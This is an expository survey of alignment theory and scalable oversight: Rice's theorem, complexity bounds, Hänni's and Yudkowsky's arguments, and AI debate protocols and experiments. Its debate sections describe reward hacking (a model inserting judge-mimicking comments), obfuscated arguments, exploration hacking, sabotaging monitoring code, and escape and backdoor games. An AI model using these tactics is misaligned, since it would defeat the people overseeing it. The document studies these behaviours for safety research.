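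For mixture-of-experts models, some results are better than people expected. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when the interpretability company Goodfire switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one such model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that someone trying to explain a given output can ignore most of the network. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

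None of these techniques gives a complete account of any network, even a transformer. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. A full account would have been a good basis for a general method, because researchers could have read a network's goals directly from it. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, because a full account had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

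Part of Lindsey's reason is that models have changed faster than the old agenda could produce results. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which may make it harder to monitor. The team has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses these tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. It is hard to attribute any of this to new architectures, because the difficulty already existed with the old one.

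### How different the designs have been

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability from the same amount of computing, has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. So the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* have had to work on models that differ in how Anthropic trained them as well as in size. If most progress had come from making the same model bigger, the continued success of alignment methods would be weak evidence that they carry over to new designs.

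But algorithms can improve without a change in the basic design, through better data, better settings and more reinforcement learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer in 2017 and 2018 as a huge improvement that grows with model size. Preference training of large language models began just after that switch, and no comparable change in design has happened since.

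Nearly every system in these studies is a network that first learned to predict human text and then had further training. Mamba and diffusion models process text differently from transformers, but they learn from much the same data and arrive at similar features. The robots of 2017 are the exception. Preference learning carried over from them to language models, which is probably the largest change of design in its history. The change happened to be a convenient one, because the language models had already learned a great deal about people.

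None of these systems was broadly superhuman, either. When Kutasov and colleagues counted cases of blackmail, they could rely on an AI judge to recognise it and on people to check the judge. No experiment has yet tested how well these methods work when nobody can tell good behaviour from bad.

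## Arguments that no general method can exist

An argument that no general method can exist has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet. Past experience isn't enough, because somebody might still find a general method. Some arguments of this kind come from the mathematics of computation, and another starts from the claim that new ways of thinking never run out.

### Rice's theorem

An obvious general method would be a verifier, a program that reads any AI system's code and reports whether the system is aligned. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* why no verifier can be right about every program.

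These arguments assume that someone has already written a perfect judge, a program that approves or rejects an AI's output for a given input. An AI is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. Every input has an output the judge would approve, and at least one input has an output it would reject.

Now suppose that a verifier *V* is always right. We can write a program *A* that does the following:

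1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs *V* on that code.
3. If *V*'s answer is "aligned", *A* gives a rejected output wherever there is one. If the answer is "misaligned", *A* gives only approved outputs.

*V* is wrong about *A* either way, so no verifier is right about every program.

This is a special case of a theorem Rice proved in 1953. Let *φ*ₓ be the function that program *x* computes, and let *P* be a set of such functions. If some programs compute a function in *P* and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *φ*ₓ is in *P*. The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, an algorithm can easily decide questions about the program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

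Christiano's definition of alignment is about motives, which a program's outputs might not reveal, but that hardly makes a verifier's job easier.

Rice's theorem applies to all programs, whether or not they are intelligent. It implies, for example, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but computer scientists have proved that many particular sorting programs do.

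### Keeping to programs that people can check

Developers don't have to align arbitrary programs, because they can choose to build ones they know how to check. Melo and colleagues make this reply themselves, and suggest building AI systems from parts and operations that people have already proved safe.

Their simplest example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. It does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always halts with an output. If the input is *L* bits long, a verifier can try all 2^*L* inputs and run the judge on each output. The program *A* can't fool this verifier, because *A* would have to run all those tests itself and no network in the class is big enough to do that. But exhaustive testing is infeasible in practice, because even a 40-character prompt is about 320 bits, which gives roughly 10⁹⁶ possible inputs.

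Using a filter takes much less work. The developer runs the judge on each output as the system produces it and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge approves. The resulting system is always aligned by the judge's standard, whatever model it contains. The alignment tax is the time needed to run the judge and the loss of some useful answers.

With a perfect judge, the filter is therefore a general method that works for every model that halts. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the filter makes systems aligned without having to find out which ones already are.

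Assuming a perfect judge assumes most of a solution to alignment, because the judge would have to recognise every harmful output, even from a system much smarter than its developers. If the output is itself a program, such as the code for a successor, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether the program's behaviour is harmful, although the judge can still reject any program that nobody has proved safe.

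Agents complicate this further because a language model running in a loop, with each output feeding into its next input, might never halt even though each step does. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They want the number of states to check to be nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000, with only about 32 final states so that human experts can analyse each one. They admit that this makes alignment decidable without making the AI aligned.

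A step limit also helps against a related argument. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem to argue that any powerful enough AI will behave unpredictably. If an AI can run any program people give it, no algorithm can predict what it will do with every input. But if the AI must stop after a million steps, running a copy for that long shows what it does with a given input.

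Another way around Rice's theorem is to let the verifier answer "don't know". It would approve only systems it can prove aligned, so it would never approve a misaligned system but would fail to approve some aligned ones. Type checkers in many programming languages work this way, rejecting some programs that would have run without trouble. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (approving every aligned one) and fast all at once. Developers can give up completeness, since they need only some aligned systems to pass.

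How much they lose depends on which systems the verifier rejects. A verifier that rejects every competitive system is useless, and nobody has proved a property as broad as alignment for today's large networks. But that limitation comes from neural networks and the methods people have for them, and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

### When the program rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying AI won't remain one of the programs its developers chose to check. Even if every version is finite and people can check it, a lasting guarantee has to cover whatever versions come later.

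Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. For a broad class of rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status under Φ. The main condition on Φ is that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

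The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample uses programs that answer questions with numbers, and an upgrade rule that adds 1 to each answer. A program is safe if it always answers and never answers 13. A program that always answers 12 is safe, but its next version is not, so the theorem applies and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stay safe. But a program that starts by answering 14 to everything will go on to 15, 16 and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to see that it will never answer 13.

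An AI could therefore keep changing and stay provably safe if it made only changes that a proof covers. When the AI itself has to find the proofs, it may run into the Löbian obstacle. The restriction might also make it less competitive than an AI that changes itself freely. But these difficulties are separate from Rice's theorem, which doesn't show how serious they are.

### What happened to the hardness assumptions

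A check can also be possible in principle but too slow to use, as interstice feared. Arguments that a check must be slow often rely on unproven assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the best known of these assumptions turned out to be false.

The problem behind it is 3-SAT. Given a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each, 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, was that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

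2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed positive *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found.

Without the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), proving that checking a network for alignment is at least as hard as 3-SAT no longer shows that the check takes exponential time. This doesn't make the check any faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold an input that large.

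Gumbau Mezquita's argument about speed uses another assumption, P ≠ PSPACE. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita claims that if these classes differ, some alignment checks have no sub-exponential algorithm. The assumption is too weak to show this, because it rules out only polynomial time for the hardest checks. A check could still take 2^√*n* steps, which is sub-exponential but not polynomial.

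P ≠ NP, which is still unproven, would imply P ≠ PSPACE. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. First, many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, and failed. Second, a fast algorithm for SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. According to the post, the first reason isn't mathematical evidence, and it looks weaker now that AI has found an algorithm for 3-SAT that people had missed.

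Rice's theorem doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Even where a hardness result holds, it usually concerns the worst case, so developers can still look for designs that are easier to check.

### How much people and AI would have to tell each other

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead measured how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about what is good. His basic result doesn't require any hardness assumption, because it allows everyone unlimited computing power.

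In the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), there are *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective *f* gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world, and there are *D* such states. The agents start with different information and may start with different prior beliefs. They then exchange messages honestly and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They have reached agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

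Pr( |E*ᵢ*[*f*] − E*ₖ*[*f*]| ≤ *ε* ) > 1 − *δ*

Here E*ᵢ*[*f*] is the score that agent *i* expects, so any two agents must probably expect nearly the same score. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every way of communicating needs at least on the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*) bits.

The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a number between 0 and 1 to within *ε*. *N*² grows like the number of pairs of agents.

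Suppose one person and one AI have to agree on a million objectives to within a thousandth. Ignoring the formula's unspecified constant, this takes about 40 million bits, or five megabytes, about the size of a photograph. The bound becomes an obstacle only when *M* is enormous, for instance when every state of a complicated world needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set. The conclusion holds if human values are as irregular as this worst case, but *M* could be much smaller if a few general principles cover most situations.

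Nayebi gets a higher bound by restricting how the agents communicate. If each bit can shift the likelihoods by only a limited factor, and the agents first work out a common prior in a particular way, they need on the order of *MN*²(*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)) bits, where *ν* measures how far apart their priors are. The bound now also grows with the number of states, which probably matters more than the number of objectives for AI systems in complicated environments.

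If two agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, they may also need about 1/*ν* samples before they can start, where *ν* is the difference between their priors. A disagreement about a one-in-a-billion event could take about a billion samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in ways nobody intended, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough world. Nayebi suggests concentrating on the most dangerous situations. Developers who suspect a particular danger can set up the situation on purpose, as the researchers who tested models for blackmail did, instead of waiting for it to come up in a random sample.

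Nayebi estimates an upper bound of about 10^(10^13) basic operations for a protocol that makes limited agents look like perfect reasoners, given two agents, one objective and very lenient thresholds. Because this is an upper bound for one protocol, it doesn't show that agreement must take that long.

Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement when the agents have unlimited computing power, whatever their objectives and starting beliefs. It needs at most on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages. So a general method exists within this model, and the lower bounds apply to the resources it needs.

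The long-run importance of this communication depends on how fast the required amount grows. If the objectives and the world stay the same, each new AI needs about the same amount, which is harmless even though it recurs. The amount could grow as fast as budgets if more capable systems faced so many new situations that *D* grew at that rate.

Agreement is also different from alignment as Christiano defines it. The assistant in his example who buys the wrong fruit is aligned but not in agreement. A manipulative AI might agree with people perfectly about what they want and use that knowledge against them. An AI that understood little about human values but reliably asked before doing anything important could avoid much of the work required in Nayebi's model. Nayebi's follow-up work takes a similar direction, focusing on a small set of values for corrigibility, which roughly means letting people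 correct an AI or switch it off.

### New ways of thinking

In *alignment is infinite*, Kaarel Hänni argues without using a theorem. Hänni defines the big alignment problem as making things go well while people, and whatever they build, keep getting better at thinking, which is much broader than Christiano's definition.

Hänni starts from the idea that there is no end to new ways of thinking, such as language, the axiomatic method in mathematics and the internet. Almost any set of values gives a reason to keep adopting new ways of thinking, because better thinking helps with nearly every project. Hänni allows for exceptions, such as someone who only wants to turn planets into diamond and could launch some fairly stupid probes and then stop thinking.

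Handling a new way of thinking well takes a lot of thought about that particular way of thinking, and people can rarely do that thinking far in advance. By the time they can see it clearly enough to analyse, it is usually already in use or about to be, and understanding it often requires trying it out. Hänni finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 identifying the internet as something to prepare for. It is just as hard to imagine anyone before Euclid understanding the axiomatic method without inventing it. Mathematicians such as Gödel discovered important things about the method only some two thousand years later.

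If all this is right, nobody can write down a fixed protocol that will handle every future way of thinking. One could object that the protocol doesn't need to contain the answers, only a finite "Grand Method" for working them out as new cases come up. Hänni replies that this is roughly like asking for a protocol for all of mathematics and science. Mathematicians have many widely useful techniques, but no fixed procedure that will produce all future mathematics. A method for finding new methods would face the same problem, and so would a method for finding such methods.

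The comparison with mathematics is good but only partly supports Hänni's conclusion. People have a protocol for checking proofs, even though nobody has one for discovering all of mathematics. The proof checker Lean accepted the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although Lean's programmers could not have known what ideas the proofs would contain. If alignment only requires checking that a proposed change is safe, a fixed procedure might cover changes that nobody foresaw.

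However, Lean can only check an exact statement. Szeider still had to confirm that the statement OpenAI gave to Lean matched the result people cared about, which he could do for 3-SAT by reading the definitions. Nobody can yet write "this successor wants what its makers want" as a formal statement, and Hänni would probably expect each new way of thinking to make people revise any such statement.

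Hänni concedes to people who hope for practical solutions that, at any particular time, making a system that is smarter than humanity and safe to make is a finite problem, and applies "infinite" to the whole series of such problems. Hänni's first example of such a system is humanity itself a year later, which will have learned more mathematics and science. Hänni also allows that people might one day have good reason to expect a long stretch of improvement to go well, as long as they kept working on each new difficulty.

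Hänni argues that the work of alignment never ends, but does not estimate how quickly the resources it requires would grow, so the alignment tax could still approach zero. Mathematics is also endless, yet it takes up a tiny share of the world's resources.

A fairly small design change, such as making a network sparser, is hardly a new way of thinking in Hänni's sense, and old alignment methods may handle it. Hänni's argument and interstice's concern are both strongest for AI systems that keep redesigning themselves over very long periods.

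### The textbook from the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, but doesn't think a solution is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice.

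His model for such an idea is a change in how artificial neurons work. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which turns each neuron's input into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers later switched to the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(*x*, 0). During training, a correction signal travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of the function it uses. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers can shrink the signal by a factor of about a million, leaving aside the effect of the weights. The slope of ReLU is 1 for any positive input, so it does not shrink the signal for those inputs.

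ReLU is extremely simple, but it took decades for anyone to discover, test and popularize it. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt at aligning a dangerously capable AI to use the equivalent of sigmoids. He thinks people would find the better methods if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that a failure with such a system would kill everyone before they could try again.

The comparison shows that a hard problem can have a simple answer that people miss for a long time, but not that alignment is such a problem. Researchers could also see that ReLU was better by training networks with it, whereas a method for aligning superintelligence might pass every test that is safe to run and then fail. Many language models have since replaced ReLU with smoother variants, though the change took little effort.

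Hänni thinks it is "confused to imagine a textbook from the future solving alignment" and expects people to need an endless library, with each new book written as the need for it arises. Hänni and Yudkowsky disagree less than this suggests, because Yudkowsky's textbook only has to be good enough for one aligned superintelligence. Hänni guesses that a textbook could probably explain how to build an AI with one limited job, such as destroying any other advanced AI for a century and then destroying itself. Hänni is much more doubtful about an AI that stays ahead of humanity indefinitely while both get smarter, because it would have to keep working out how to become smarter safely.

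The textbook also wouldn't help interstice's paperclip-maker much unless it covered the successors the AI would build, and Yudkowsky's claim leaves that open. If Hänni is right that people seldom understand a new way of thinking before they use it, each successor could bring back Yudkowsky's problem of having to succeed on the first try. People have been able to deal with many of the internet's problems after they appeared because none of the early mistakes was fatal.

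## Debate and other oversight meant to work at any capability

A filter that blocks every bad output would align a system of any design, but it would need a perfect judge. Researchers on scalable oversight try to work with an imperfect judge by having AI systems help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. The best-developed proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about a question, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner.

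The judge sees only what the systems write, so debate doesn't restrict their architecture. Irving and colleagues considered this important because a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones.

### One debate, step by step

In a small version of one of their examples, two systems debate how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. Papers on debate usually call the systems Alice and Bob. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice answers seven.

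1. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 16, which should be two.
2. Alice splits that range and claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 12.
3. Alice claims one prime in 9 and 10, and one in 11 and 12. Bob disputes the count for 9 and 10.
4. Alice claims that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

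At each step, Alice's counts must add up to her previous total, which is false, so at least one of them is false too. If Alice had answered six and counted honestly, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute. The judge checks only one number, and the two systems would need only twenty splits to narrow a range of about a million numbers to one.

Debates about everyday questions work in a similar way. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time. Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments have to settle whether this is true in any particular setting.

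The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. Let *H* be a judge that runs in polynomial time. By itself, *H* can answer the questions in P. If an AI system proposes answers and *H* checks them, the pair can handle NP. In a debate about question *q*, Alice can force a win if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Alice can make an opening statement that leaves her a reply to whatever Bob says, and so on until the judge accepts. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. So a limited judge could in principle supervise far more powerful systems. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

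### What honesty costs

An honest system with limited computing power could lose a debate because the truth takes longer to work out than a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this by letting the honest side win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the paper's basic result, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to debate a problem that takes *T* steps to solve, and the logarithm is only about 20 when *T* is a million.

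The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If an AI system drafted a contract, a person would have to judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also studies how few bits of a debate a judge must read, and finds that very few are enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar reductions in the judge's work with only one AI system, which has to prove its answer to the judge.

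The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in enough detail for people to check any part of it. For a large program, that means explaining why every piece of the code works. In the debate about primes, by contrast, Alice and Bob could skip everything outside the disputed range.

### Obfuscated arguments

Skipping parts of the argument creates a different problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which one is false.

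Suppose that *x* is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that *x* is itself prime. A fast test tells both systems that this is false. Alice defends her claim by dividing the numbers from 2 to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor *x*, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. If Bob guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice can then split the range he picks in the same way. Making both systems more capable doesn't obviously help, because Alice can then choose harder parts.

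*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving Alice the job of finding the error. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice's reward for correctly pointing out an error in Bob's probabilities increases with the size of the error.

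In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Alice doesn't know which one does either. Whichever range she picks, Bob's probability is probably wrong by only a tenth, and at the next level by only a hundredth, so Alice gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. Suppose that a true conclusion depends on a hundred steps, all of which have to be correct. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong, without knowing which. This gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct, which is nearly right, yet makes the conclusion certainly false. The protocol can therefore accept only arguments that are stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

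P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

The hundred-step argument has a *ρ* of 100. By contrast, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

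Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice who uses an unstable argument. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, and each true answer rejected because of it adds to the alignment tax. Mathematical proofs, for example, are unstable because one wrong step invalidates them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them in Lean.

They prove that if Alice knows the answers to the subclaims and the arguments are stable, Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5*ε* once training reaches the intended equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Bob plays the best response to Alice's strategy, and Alice can't do noticeably better by switching to another. Both assumptions are strict. With a *ρ* of 4, three levels of subclaims and an *ε* of 1 per cent, each can fail on at most one question in 25,600. Bob's work could also be enormous, because the bound on it includes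 a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They then worked with Brown-Cohen to devise a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this protocol.

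In this version, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporting it must then be misreported, so each random pick from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, and ten picks expose it at least about 94 per cent of the time. Bob doesn't need to know where the lie is. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

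Checking an argument with *d* levels takes about *ρ*^*d* debates. With 99 subclaims per step, five levels and a *ρ* of 4, that is about a thousand debates for an argument with some 9.5 billion parts. If *ρ* stayed at 4 as arguments got deeper, the number of debates would grow as roughly the 0.3 power of the argument's full size. It would therefore shrink relative to that size, as the workload of a general method should. But this advantage disappears as *ρ* approaches the number of subclaims per step, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box.

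### Debates with real models and people

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and to help much less when everyone had the same information. Most of these experiments used debate only to judge finished answers and didn't train the debaters.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained a model through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model solve competition-style mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged its answers without knowing the correct ones. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge. For instance, less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained comments made to look like the judge's own. Its reward kept rising while its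 accuracy fell.

Adding a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near there, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. When the researchers weakened the judge, an extra round of debate made up for much of the loss, which is encouraging for using the method with larger gaps in ability.

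The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters trained this way will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. If each stronger critic finds a new weakness in the judge, developers may have to keep inventing new restrictions.

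In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems to find out when a critic helps. Debate improved the judging in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Neither was true of the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the three successes involved the most capable models.

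*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for either statement, didn't help.

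People who had read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five, compared with half the time for a coin toss. AI judges gave less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The reliability of AI judges matters because companies can't afford to have people judge every debate in a long training run.

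### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini", and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

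1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted curves relating general ability to skill in each game, then used the curves to estimate how well a Guard could oversee a model whose general rating was 400 points higher.

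| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds, but success still generally fell as the total gap grew. The curve for debate levels off at about 50%, the success rate of a judge who picks a side at random, which makes debate look much better than the other methods.

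How quickly each side improves may matter more in the long run. On one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. The games are simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, so the percentages are a poor guide to real systems.

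Engels and colleagues also show how quickly small risks add up. If oversight has to succeed *n* times and fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of never failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In interstice's example, an effort yields an aligned system 99 per cent of the time. With that 1 per cent failure rate, at least one failure becomes more likely than not after 69 rounds.

### From a theorem to a safety case

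Experiments can test oversight only across the capability gaps between existing systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks such evidence may be too weak for more advanced AI, and that fully verifying a system mathematically may be too hard. It therefore aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a process with enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity, will produce a system that meets some specification.

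In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out how a company might use such a proof. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for a somewhat superhuman AI system that does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage it. The company would have to show four things:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
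2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below some limit *ε* while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of *ε*.

The theorems about debate protocols mainly support the second claim, but they don't fully establish it. People still have to judge the final subclaims correctly. Some true answers may also have no step-by-step argument, for instance when an experienced researcher has learned from many examples which projects tend to work. Even a correct verdict may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can choose and frame accurate evidence so that the judge also draws unintended conclusions.

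The danger of the remaining errors depends on whether the system can choose where they occur. Suppose a system takes a million actions and gets one in a thousand wrong. A thousand random mistakes would mostly be a nuisance, but a system that could choose where to make them might put them all in the code that monitors it. UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats errors as random, whereas in the worst case for safety the system controls them.

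Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case and limit the harm that errors could cause. Their AI would work in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and send out a research report, after which its environment would be reset. Further debates would check the report before anyone used it. They accept that this approach probably won't work for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a few bad actions could be catastrophic. The safety case so far therefore covers only a limited range of capability, although the debate game itself has no such limit.

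### Why the design still matters

A company would also have to show that training reached the equilibrium that the theorems describe. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory analyses the game without addressing whether the debaters can learn to play it. They construct cases where opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would make only a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, a learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of *d* × *k* if the judge is wrong *k* times. These are worst cases, but they show that a proof about perfect play doesn't guarantee a good result from training.

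A capable system might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the system tries. If Bob never uses a strong counterargument, he is never rewarded for it, and Alice never learns to answer it. Their scores would still level off, and to an outside observer this would look the same as reaching the real equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues suggest some tests that rely only on the systems' behaviour, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed and checking whether Alice's reward drops. But if Bob is deliberately holding back, it might continue to do so during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new ways to look inside the network, and UK AISI also thinks some understanding of it is likely to be necessary.

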